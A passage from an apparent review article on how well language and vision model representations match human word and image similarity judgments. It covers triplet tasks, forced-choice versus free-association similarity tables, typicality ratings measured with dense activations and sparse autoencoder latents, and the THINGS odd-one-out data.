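| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| OpenELM-450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

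The human average of 0.82 is the share of individual choices that match the majority. It describes a typical rater and is not a ceiling, because a model that always matched the majority would score 1. Each tuned model's best layer scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A method that compares words by people's ratings of the sensations and movements they involve scores 0.74. Layer scores did not vary consistently with the number of parameters, and the highest-scoring base model, OpenELM, had only 450 million.

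These scores are slightly too high, because the researchers picked each model's best layer on the same triplets they used to score it. If a layer's true accuracy is 0.80, chance moves its score by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{2539}}=0.008.$$

If a model had 100 equally good layers with independent errors, the best would score about 0.82 by luck. This effect is large enough to make the comparison with the human average uncertain, but far too small to explain the larger gaps in the table.

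The position of the best layer varies between models. In OpenELM-1.1B, accuracy rises almost steadily until the last third of the layers, while in Gemma2-2B it has two peaks with a dip between them. The dip is much shallower in the tuned Gemma models. Comparing models at one fixed depth would therefore favor some families over others. Accuracy changes most smoothly along the residual stream and most erratically across the outputs of single attention steps.

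The layers are much worse at showing where people disagree, even though a layer can match the majority's choice on four triplets in five. People agree strongly on some triplets and split almost evenly on others, so a human-like layer should place the two targets at clearly different distances from the anchor in the first case and at similar distances in the second. To measure the strength of a layer's preference, the researchers divided the smaller distance by the larger and subtracted the result from 1. Distances of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.2, a weak preference. This measure's correlation with people's agreement stayed below 0.4 in every model, so it explains less than 16% of the variation. Borghesani and colleagues had also asked raters how close each pair of words was, and the gap between the two targets' ratings correlated with agreement much more strongly, at 0.8. Some of this advantage is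 unfair, because the formulas differ and the ratings came from the same people.

### Instruction tuning or the chat template

In the table, the best layer of Qwen-2.5-0.5B scores 0.66 in the base model and 0.80 in the instruction-tuned model. For Minitron-4B, the scores are 0.59 and 0.78, while those for Llama and OpenELM hardly change. *Cat, Rat, Meow* concludes that tuning brought the layers of some models closer to human judgment. But the comparison changes both the training and the input, because the base models received the bare word and the tuned models received it inside a chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message.

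The input could matter a lot for Qwen. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, examined why a few tokens, often the first one in a text, get enormous values in a few dimensions. Once the model normalizes the token's activation, these values make it nearly constant. In Qwen2.5-7B, they appear around the fifth of 28 layers and disappear only in the last two. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's activation becomes almost identical for very different inputs.

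Many models put a special start token in first position before every text, but Qwen models don't. When a base Qwen model reads only *cat*, the word itself comes first, and its activation may carry little information about cats. Subtracting the mean would not fully fix this, because when a word is split into several tokens, its last token is not in first position. A chat template puts other tokens first, which removes the problem. This would explain why Qwen gains so much from "tuning" and Llama, which has a start token, gains so little. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone tests base and tuned models on the same input.

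Other evidence also points to the input. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used the activations of ten models to predict people's ratings of and reactions to thousands of words. All 58 properties they tested, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is, were easier to predict when the word was in a sentence than when it was alone. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares base and tuned models on a direction related to the use of analogies. At the best-matching pair of layers, the cosine between the two versions' directions was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen-2.5 and only 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is the opposite of what one would expect if tuning had reorganized Qwen's layers and left Llama's alone. However, the comparison covers only one kind of direction, and the Qwen cosines were only 0.17 to 0.46 when the same layer was compared in both versions.

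### Small models whose answers fall behind their layers

Among the models that could follow the answer format, Qwen-2.5-0.5B has the widest gap between its hidden layers and its answers. Its best layer agrees with the majority on 80% of triplets, while its answers agree on 44%, which is no better than guessing. Llama-3.2-1B is similar, with 80% and 48%. The gap shrinks as models get larger, and the two scores are about equal at 7 to 9 billion parameters.

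Invalid replies explain little of this, since only 4% of Qwen-2.5-0.5B's answers were invalid. The OpenELM models, however, scored 0 because they almost never replied in the required form, although their best layers reached 0.77 to 0.81. Most models also scored close to 0 when given the short question that people had seen, because they didn't reply with a single word. The order of the two targets had a large effect only on the smaller Qwen models.

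*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) describes this problem more generally. A test of a model's knowledge also tests its ability to interpret and carry out the task. In the paper's experiments on reasoning, word prediction and grammar, models scored lower on more demanding tests, and the drop was largest for small models. The triplet question requires a model to keep track of three words, compare two pairs and reply with only one word, while computing a cosine requires none of these steps. Comparing the probabilities that the small models gave to the two targets would have been fairer to them than reading their written replies.

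The models tested in *Cat, Rat, Meow* include two small ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The larger one's answers agreed with people on 80% of triplets, but its best layer reached only 71%. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that a model's layers may set an approximate upper limit on how well its answers agree with people. The researchers suggest that a model can work out the comparison over many steps of text, so no single layer has to contain it in a simple form. Both models also build on versions of Qwen trained for mathematics, which may explain their weak layers.

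### Agreement with people in larger models

Later work on larger models measures either their answers or their hidden layers, but does not compare the two. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models with up to 42 billion parameters which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 such questions about 128 objects. The researchers used each model's answers to build a map of the objects, then compared it with a map built from people's choices among images of the same objects.

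Instruction tuning predicted agreement with people better than any other property, even after Studdiford and colleagues accounted for size and model family. This result covers only the models' answers, and may partly reflect how badly base models follow the request. Larger models agreed more with people, but size had no clear effect of its own once the statistical model included other properties, such as layer width. Some open models agreed with people about everyday objects more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.4 is much better at hard tasks. FastText, a method from the 2010s that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well.

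*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for newer models. People and five models rated words on ten aspects of meaning, and GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 matched the pattern of human ratings better than GPT-3.5 did. But the measure of model size was only a ranking of the five models, and it explained about 16% of the variation.

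### From a table of choices to a table of similarities

In the second experiment, Schiekiera and colleagues studied how much a model's answers reveal about its hidden layers. They used eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two tasks from psychology.

In *forced choice*, the model received a cue word with 16 candidates and picked the two "most similar or closely related" to it. For each cue, a program shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 groups, so each of them appeared once as a candidate and each cue collected 626 picks. In *free association*, the model received only the cue and listed the first five words it associated with it. Each cue was repeated 126 times, with some randomness in the answers, which gives 630 responses. Altogether the models completed more than 17.5 million trials.

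Either task yields a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response. Two cues count as similar if the model responds to them in similar ways, so *robin* and *penguin* can come out close even if the model never picks one for the other. Here is an invented example with three picks per cue:

| Cue | wing | beak | ice | nail | wood | thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
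| penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cosine of the rows is 0.67 for *robin* and *penguin* and 0.33 for *robin* and *hammer*. The second value comes entirely from *thing*, which the model picks for everything. To remove such effects, Schiekiera and colleagues replaced the counts with *positive pointwise mutual information*:

$$\text{PPMI}(i,j)=\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}\right).$$

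$P(i,j)$ is the share of all picks that fall in the cell for cue $i$ and response $j$, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares in that cell's row and column. A response gets a positive value only if it follows the cue more often than its overall popularity predicts. In the example, *thing* gets $\log(3/3)=0$, *wing* gets $\log(3/2)=0.41$, and a word picked for a single cue gets $\log 3=1.10$. The cosine of *robin* and *penguin* falls to 0.12, and that of *robin* and *hammer* falls to 0. Doing this for all 5,000 cues gives a table of similarities, which RSA can compare with the table from any layer.

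### What a model's layers resemble

Schiekiera and colleagues compared the layers with five tables of similarities. Two came from the model's own answers and two from older sources of word vectors, FastText and BERT. The fifth, the *cross-model consensus*, averages the cosines in all layers of the other seven models. It shows how much of a model's geometry is shared by models in general. The correlations below are averages over all models, layers and ways of extracting activations. The other columns give the share of a word's nearest neighbors in the model's layers that are also its nearest neighbors in the table being compared.

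| Source of the second table | Correlation | Shared among nearest 5 | Shared among nearest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A model's layers thus resemble the layers of other models much more than they resemble its own answers. Schiekiera and colleagues describe the result more favorably, noting that forced choice recovers about 58% of the consensus's agreement with the layers. That figure is a ratio of correlations (0.43 to 0.74). If we square the correlations to get the variance explained, forced choice explains 18% and the consensus 55%, so forced choice explains about a third as much.

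The low value for BERT probably understates what BERT contains. The vectors came from its final layer, and Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the final layer was not the best for any of their 58 word properties in any model. The vectors may also not have been mean-centered, since Schiekiera and colleagues describe that step only for the activations of the eight main models.

The high consensus may overstate how closely two individual models agree, because averaging over seven models and all their layers cancels out much that is peculiar to any one of them. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models pair by pair on sentences from the web. The correlation between two models' tables was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest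 0.5% to the other. The tables seem to agree that a sentence about cooking is far from one about tax law, but much less on which of two cooking sentences is closer to a third. The nouns share about half of their five nearest neighbors, but that figure measures overlap, so we can't compare it directly with these correlations.

### Why forced choice reveals more than free association

The two tasks produced almost the same number of responses per cue, but forced choice matched the hidden layers far better, probably mainly because of how the responses were distributed across words. In forced choice, the 626 picks for each cue are all different words, about one in eight of all the nouns. Even two unrelated cues would share about 78 picks by chance, so the difference between 90 and 110 shared picks is informative about how close two cues are. In free association, models repeated themselves so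 often that the 630 responses to each cue contained only about 22 different words, while the average model used about 18,600 different words across all cues. Most pairs of cues share no responses, so their cosine is 0 whether the words are distantly related or completely unrelated.

The results for nearest neighbors support this explanation. Free association did almost as well as forced choice for the five closest words (0.18 against 0.20), because close words share associations. It fell behind when the measure also covered more distant words. Compressing the free-association table into a few hundred dimensions, which fills in some of the gaps, improved its match with the layers, but the same compression made little difference to forced choice. Forced choice also had a larger advantage for abstract nouns than for concrete groups such as foods.

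Forced choice requires the model to compare words, while free association only requires it to produce words it associates with a given word. Neither task separates similarity from relatedness. The forced-choice instructions, for example, include a sample answer that gives *cat* and *leash* as the two best matches for *dog*.

### The extraction prompt moves the peak

The layer where word meaning is found depends on how the researcher extracts the activations. When Schiekiera and colleagues took each noun's activations from a short question about its meaning or from the task instructions, the layers matched forced choice best at about 30% of the model's depth. When they averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match was at about 72%. In a model with 32 layers, these depths correspond to layers 10 and 23. The averaged activations also matched forced choice less well,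 with a mean correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the prompts.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences mix a word's different senses and topics, while a prompt about the word keeps the focus on it. But Tikhomirova and Wulff compared the same question about meaning with the same kind of average, and found that averaging better predicted people's ratings and reactions. The results may differ because the forced-choice task, like the prompts, presents a word without a sentence, while people's ratings draw on all the ways they have met the word. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, the choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of model. The bare words in *Cat, Rat, Meow* correspond to the method that did worst.

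The consensus also depends on the prompt. Its correlation with a model's layers was about 0.80 when all models read the nouns in the same short prompt, and 0.57 with averaged sentences. Some of the shared geometry may therefore come from how models process that prompt.

### Predicting the similarities of new words

A correlation of 0.43 doesn't show whether forced choice reveals anything particular to the model, since the model's answers may only reflect what all models have in common. To test this, Schiekiera and colleagues set aside 1,000 nouns and fitted a regression on pairs of the remaining 4,000 to predict the cosines in a model's layers. They then applied the regression to the 499,500 pairs among the held-out nouns.

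With FastText, BERT and the cross-model consensus as predictors, the regression explained 0.569 of the variance on average. Adding both kinds of answers raised this by 0.018, to 0.587. The reported average gain was 0.022 from adding forced choice alone and 0.002 from adding free association alone. These averages are inconsistent, because adding both predictors should help at least as much as adding one. Without mean-centering, the combined gain of 0.010 is instead larger than the sum of the separate gains, 0.004 and about 0. The averages may cover different sets of layers or models. With a gain of either 0.018 or 0.022, a model's answers add only about 2 percentage points to what other models' layers already predict.

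The gain is uneven across the 32 combinations of model and extraction method. For Gemma 2 with averaged sentences it was 0.159, which alone adds about 0.005 to the overall average.

Schiekiera and colleagues propose forced choice as a way to study closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. But the layers of several open models would probably give a better rough map of word similarities than the closed model's own answers. The answers are more useful for telling models apart. Given a cue's similarities to 1,000 other words, a simple classifier identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time for forced choice and 58.7% for free association. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. However, a model could be recognizable by patterns that have little to do with its geometry, such as choosing candidates early in the list more often.

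### Whether the geometry causes the answers

Both experiments measure correlations, which can arise without any causal link between a layer's geometry and the answers. For example, cats and rats appear in similar sentences in a model's training text. This could place the two words close together in the model's layers and also teach it to answer *rat*, even if the part of the network that produces the answer never uses the distance between them. A model's layers and answers can also differ, as in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, whose layers contain an ordering of the words that its answers hardly reflect.

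Comparing the extraction prompts doesn't show whether the geometry during the task drove the choices either. The layers matched forced choice equally well (0.46) whether the activations came from the forced-choice or the free-association instructions. If the geometry did drive the choices, we might expect a better match with the forced-choice instructions, but the two sets of instructions may produce very similar activations.

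An intervention would be more informative. While a model is choosing between *rat* and *meow*, researchers could shift the activation of *cat* at one layer towards that of *meow* and see whether the model picks *meow* more often. They would also need to try a shift of the same size in a random direction, because any large disturbance can change an answer. If only the shift towards *meow* made the model pick it more often, and the same pattern held for many triplets, that would be good evidence that the model uses these distances when it chooses.

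## Typical and untypical birds: sparse features against dense activations

People find some members of a category more *typical* than others. For example, they find robins more typical of birds than penguins. If a model's distances reflected these judgments, *robin* would lie nearer to *bird* than *penguin* does. A model can get this order wrong even if it separates birds from tools. Two recent studies looked for the order, one in ordinary (dense) activations and the other in the sets of latents that sparse autoencoders find in them.

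### Ratings of typicality

The best-known ratings come from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). She had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds and furniture, by how well each member fitted their idea of the category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. Her instructions gave the example of a retriever as a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese as less so. The average ratings from random halves of the students correlated at 0.97 or higher, so noise in the ratings can't explain a low correlation with a model.

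People are less consistent about items at the edges of categories. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students on two occasions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, and asked 24 others to rate typicality. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagreed about bookends. On such borderline items they contradicted their own earlier answers up to 22% of the time, according to the textbook section *5.2 Nature of Categories*. A test that allows only one correct category per word is therefore stricter than people's own judgments.

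In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had students list the attributes of category members and found that typical members shared more attributes with the rest of the category. If latents work like these attributes, typical birds should share more latents with other birds.

### Categories and typicality in dense activations

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitized ratings of 1,049 items from Rosch's 1975 study, her smaller 1973 study, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's study. They compared these ratings with the static embeddings (the looked-up token vectors) and the activations in every hidden layer of more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters. For the hidden layers, they put each word in a sentence like "This is a robin" and, if the model split the word into pieces, averaged the activations over those pieces.

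To test categories, they let an algorithm called k-means sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are human categories. They scored the match with *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), which Bolik and colleagues write as

$$\text{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)-E}{\max(H(U),H(V))-E}.$$

$U$ is the human grouping and $V$ the model's. $I(U;V)$ is how much information a word's cluster gives about its category, $H$ is how much is needed to know the category exactly, and $E$ is the average $I$ for random clusters of the same sizes. Suppose *robin*, *penguin*, *hammer* and *saw* are sorted into two clusters of two, so $H$ is 1 bit. If the clusters are the birds and the tools, $I$ is 1 bit. If each cluster holds one bird and one tool, $I$ is 0. Only one of the three ways to pair the words separates birds from tools, so $E=1/3$. The right clusters score $(1-1/3)/(1-1/3)=1$, the wrong ones score $(0-1/3)/(1-1/3)=-0.5$,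 and random sorting scores 0 on average.

Hidden layers did fairly well. The best layer of each model reached an AMI of about 0.55 on average, and BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Static embeddings did worse. Shani and colleagues give their average as about 0.45, but most of the values they list for individual models and datasets are below 0.15, and Bolik and colleagues got 0.06 to 0.12 for eight models. The lower figures are more believable. So for most language models, the categories appear only after the layers have processed the word.

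To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues took the cosine between each item and its category name, such as *robin* and *bird*, and correlated the resulting ranking with people's. Their results captions describe a different measure, the cosine between each item and the center of its category. The table gives some of the correlations for static embeddings and for the hidden layer that recovered categories best. Word2Vec and GloVe have no hidden layers to test.

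| Model | Rosch 1975, static | Rosch 1975, hidden | McCloskey and Glucksberg, static | McCloskey and Glucksberg, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | – | 0.44 | – |
| GloVe | 0.33 | – | 0.35 | – |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| T5-large | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
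| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.10 |

Older methods that give each word one fixed vector did best, and most generative models stayed below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers that separate categories best are systematically worse than static embeddings at capturing typicality. This is true of BERT-large and the CLIP text encoders, but not of models in general. On Rosch's 1975 ratings, the hidden layer had a lower correlation than the static embeddings in 15 of the 30 models with both results, a higher one in 13, and an equal one in two.

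The correlations may also understate how much information about typicality the models contain, because each one seems to be calculated over a whole dataset rather than within each category. The values marked as significant are consistent with sample sizes of 48, 552 and 449, the full sizes of the three datasets. For example, a model might rank three birds and three fruits exactly as people do within each category, but give every bird a higher cosine with *bird* than any fruit has with *fruit*. If people rate the best bird and the best fruit equally, and likewise the middle and worst ones, the rank correlation is 1 within each category but only 0.48 over all six words. A fairer test ranks each category separately, as Bolik and colleagues later did.

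Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from a third measure, which scores a set of clusters by

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta D.$$

$I(X;C)$ is the number of bits the clusters $C$ give about which item $X$ is meant, $D$ is the average squared distance of items from the center of their cluster, and $\beta$, which is 1 here, sets their relative weight. Lower scores are better. Clusters from the models always scored better than people's categories, which the paper takes as evidence that models compress meaning aggressively while people keep more nuance. But $D$ measures distances inside the model, and k-means chooses clusters to make those distances small. People's categories were therefore very unlikely to score better, so the comparison is weak evidence about how people organize concepts.

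### Ranking birds by shared latents

Bolik and colleagues repeated the tests with latents in place of cosines. Latents are attractive for this purpose because people can often interpret them individually, and a list of interpretable features seems closer to a human concept than a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The researchers used the same sentence and recorded which latents were active on the word. If the model splits a word into pieces, the word's set contains every latent active on at least one piece.

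They compared sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared latents divided by the number active for either word. In the earlier example, latents 3, 17, 40 and 512 were active for *robin* and 3, 40 and 77 for *penguin*. If latents 3, 17 and 40 are active for *bird*, it shares three of four with *robin*, for an index of 0.75, and two of four with *penguin*, for 0.5, so *robin* ranks as the more typical bird. The index also depends on the size of the sets. If ten more latents, for snow, swimming and so on, were active for *penguin*, its index would fall to 2/14, or 0.14, though it would still share two latents with *bird*. Words split into several pieces tend to have larger sets and so lower scores, whether or not they are typical.

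The sparse measure recovered human categories about as well as dense cosines in the Gemma 3 models and less well in most of the other models. The table gives the AMI at each model's best layer and, for the sparse measure, with the best available autoencoder.

| Model | Dense cosine | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
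| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The small wins for sparse features on the three largest Gemma models mean little, because each is the best of six autoencoders against a single set of dense activations. A typical Gemma autoencoder did worse than the dense cosine.

The index had almost no correlation with people's typicality rankings. In every model and at every depth, the correlations for individual categories scattered around zero, as did those for static cosines. Crimes were an exception for static cosines, which had a strong negative correlation with people's ratings in many models and a strong positive one in Llama 3.1 8B. This category comes from Rosch's 1973 study, which had six items per category. With six items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a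 standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}=0.45$, so large values of either sign are unsurprising.

The sparse rankings agreed with the dense cosines from the same layer, partly because the autoencoder computes its latents from that layer's activation. The agreement was clearly positive but well short of perfect, so the index isn't just a noisy copy of the cosine. Still, splitting an activation into interpretable parts did not bring the similarities closer to human judgments.

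Shared latents do capture coarser similarity. Bolik and colleagues took 30,000 text snippets from the Pile, a large public collection, and grouped them by how many latents their tokens had in common. One group contained reports of political conferences, and another lists of the meanings of a name. These are only examples, but they fit the AMI results, in which the sets separate kinds of things and fail only to order the items within each kind.

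### Adding an adjective to a noun

In their second experiment, Bolik and colleagues asked whether an activation behaves like a *bag of features*. In this view, each feature is either present or absent, and adding a property adds its features without changing the others. For example, if *shovel* has latents for tools and digging, the same word in "This is a yellow shovel" should keep them and gain some for yellow.

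The method can produce this behavior on suitable data. The researchers first made artificial activations by adding up known feature directions and trained autoencoders on them. They then compared the latents for a pair of features with the combined latents for each feature alone. In activations of 50 dimensions with up to 100 features, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, and it stayed high in larger versions if the autoencoder was wide enough. The test was easy, though, because it combined only two features at a time, while a noun in a real model may have dozens of active latents.

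For real models they built 200 sequences, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives for color, size, condition and the like. They always compared the latents on the noun itself, and measured the share of its original latents that had disappeared:

$$R=\frac{|F(t_0)\setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}.$$

$F(t_0)$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone, and $F(t_k)$ is the set active on the noun when $k$ adjectives precede it. If latents 5, 9, 21, 60 and 88 are active on *shovel* alone, and latents 5, 21, 60 and 140 are active on *shovel* after *yellow*, two of the original five are no longer active, so $R = 2/5 = 0.4$.

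Real losses were typically between 20% and 60%. They were smaller in early layers and, after a single adjective, levelled off near 50% in deep layers. Five adjectives raised the rate by roughly another 20 points, but the first caused the largest loss. If a noun has 100 active latents, loses 40 and gains 40 new ones, the two sets share 60 of 140 latents, a Jaccard index of 0.43. By this measure, a shovel and a yellow shovel would be rather different.

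Some loss is reasonable. *Shovel* by itself may activate latents for the usual color of a shovel, and *yellow* should switch those off. The noun also follows an adjective instead of *a*, so latents that depend on the previous word may change even when the object described doesn't. This could be why the first adjective matters most. Adding a word with almost no content, as in "This is a certain shovel", would show how much of the loss comes from changing the previous word.

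Bolik and colleagues considered two technical explanations. One is *feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to activate when a more specific one is active. For example, a latent for tools might be inactive when a latent for garden tools is active. The Gemma autoencoders were trained in a way that reduces absorption, but they lost latents at similar rates to the others, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because the other autoencoders also belong to models other than Gemma.

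The other explanation is interference. Latent directions overlap, so adding several of them can push the activation away from the direction of an unrelated latent. When the researchers added random latent directions to a noun's activation, some layers of the Gemma models lost latents at rates similar to those seen with real adjectives. But in these models the losses from random directions were largest in early and middle layers, while the losses from adjectives grow with depth. The added vector was also as long as the activation, so a similar rate of loss doesn't show that an ordinary adjective causes this much interference.

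These results are fairly strong evidence against reading an active set as a list of an object's properties. When a latent is inactive in one sentence, the model may still have the corresponding information about the object, and a concept may not keep the same latents in another phrase. It is less clear whether the models or the autoencoders are responsible. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few latents, which favors replacing two with one where possible. GPT-2's autoencoder keeps a fixed number of latents active, so every new latent must displace an old one and the bag-of-features test can't succeed.

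### Model size, activation levels and context

The main figures in Bolik and colleagues' paper come from Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model. Its size alone is not a serious problem, because they repeated the tests in models up to 100 times larger and found the same overall pattern. Increasing the dictionary size from about 16,000 to 262,000 latents left the best AMI at 0.44 in Gemma 3 27B and lowered it from 0.46 to 0.41 in the 12B model. The larger dictionaries still didn't capture typicality.

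Reducing latents to on or off is a more serious limitation. Suppose the five latents for *shovel* have levels of 6, 4, 3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two switch off after *yellow*. The set loses 40% of its latents but only $0.3/13.3$, or about 2%, of its total strength. Something similar may be happening in the real data. In Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, and around 80% of these were near zero on the noun at the layer where they disappeared. In Mistral 7B, almost all of the lost latents had clearly negative values, meaning that the activation pointed away from them. Even where values were near zero after the loss, they don't show how strong the latents were before it, so the real loss by strength could be small or large.

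Keeping the levels would give a better estimate of how much an adjective changes, but the similarities may still not reflect typicality. A good autoencoder can nearly rebuild the dense activation from all the levels, and cosines between dense activations don't reflect typicality either. A measure that compares the lists of levels directly would still differ from the dense cosine, because it would ignore the overlap between the latents' directions.

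The dense baseline might improve with centering. Bolik and colleagues' formula compares activations without first subtracting their mean, and subtracting it can change which of two words is closer to a third. Centering wouldn't affect the k-means clusters in Shani and colleagues' study, since moving all the vectors by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. If centering brought dense cosines closer to people's ratings, the sparse measure would look worse by comparison, and the claim that activations lack typicality would be weaker.

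The words also had very little context. In a generative model, the only context for *robin* in "This is a robin" is the three words before it. For some categories the sentence is ungrammatical ("This is a furniture"). Shani and colleagues tried eight sentence templates and found that category recovery was stable, but Tikhomirova and Wulff's results on word properties suggest that averaging over many natural sentences would better test what a model has learned about a word.

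Both studies also compare items with the category's name, whereas Rosch and Mervis found that typical items resemble other members of the category. The word *bird* occurs in phrases such as *bird cage*, *bird flu* and *bird watching*, which have little to do with how birdlike a robin is. Averaging the overlap between *robin* and every other bird would follow their finding more closely.

A model's predictions reflect typicality more than these cosines do. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested 19 models on simple statements of category membership and on inferences about categories, and found moderate effects of typicality. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) reports correlations of about 0.40 with human ratings for ten categories in the larger versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological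 Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023), the probability a model gave to the category word rose with the typicality of the item in the prompt for nearly all categories. However, *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which used Italian words, reports low agreement with people on tasks that included typicality judgments, with large differences between subject areas.

In GPT-2 Medium, the cosine between the activations for an item and its category's name correlates with Rosch's 1975 typicality ratings at only 0.06 to 0.11, so the model probably encodes some information about typicality that this cosine doesn't capture. The cosine combines everything in the two activations, including spelling, grammar and topic, while a prediction can depend on just the few directions that matter for whether a robin is a bird.

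## Judging the odd one out among three images

A cosine weights each direction in an embedding by how large the values along it are, whether or not that direction matters to people's judgments of similarity. To test whether this explains why cosines differ from those judgments, researchers can learn new weights from people's choices. They have done this mostly with images, for which they have millions of choices.

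The choices come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Hebart and colleagues, who built it, showed people photographs of three different objects and asked which was the odd one out. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200 of them.

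Choosing the odd one out also selects the most similar pair. Someone who picks the candelabra from *cat*, *dog* and *candelabra* has judged the cat and the dog to be the most alike. The third object supplies the context for comparing the other two, as Poland and Norway did in Tversky's question about Austria. Most random triplets contain three quite different things, so the choices mainly reflect broad categories such as animals and food.

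### How far people agree with each other

Some triplets have no obvious odd one out, such as *knife*, *table* and *candelabra*. Hebart and colleagues therefore collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. If 15 people choose the table, 6 the knife and 4 the candelabra, a model can match at most 15 of the 25 choices, or 60%. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) report in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that the limit over all these triplets is 67.2%, give or take a percentage point. Guessing gives 33.3%, so a model that matches 50% of people's choices is about halfway between guessing and the limit.

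### Reading a choice from three embeddings

The 2022 study computes the cosine for each of the three pairs of images. It counts the pair with the highest cosine as the most similar and takes the remaining image as the model's choice of odd one out.

Suppose a model gives each image an embedding of two numbers, one for green, leafy texture and one for being an animal. A lizard on a branch gets (3, 1), a fern (3, 0) and a dog (0, 1). The cosine is 0.95 for lizard and fern, 0.32 for lizard and dog, and 0 for fern and dog. The lizard and fern are the most similar pair, so the model picks the dog as the odd one out, although most people would probably pick the fern.

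A softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

$$p(\{a,b\})=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}}+e^{S_{ac}}+e^{S_{bc}}}.$$

$S_{ab}$ is the similarity of images $a$ and $b$, and $p(\{a,b\})$ is the probability that they are the most similar pair. For lizard and fern, the probability is $2.58/(2.58+1.37+1)=0.52$. Researchers can use these probabilities to train a model on people's choices, but they don't affect which image the model picks.

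### Architecture, size, training data and objective

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared dozens of vision models from 2022 and earlier, most of them trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes. The table gives some of their results. The last column shows agreement after a learned transformation, which the next part explains.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people, original | Agreement, transformed |
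|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 71.6% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| NASNet-L | ImageNet labels | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | ImageNet without labels | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labeled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

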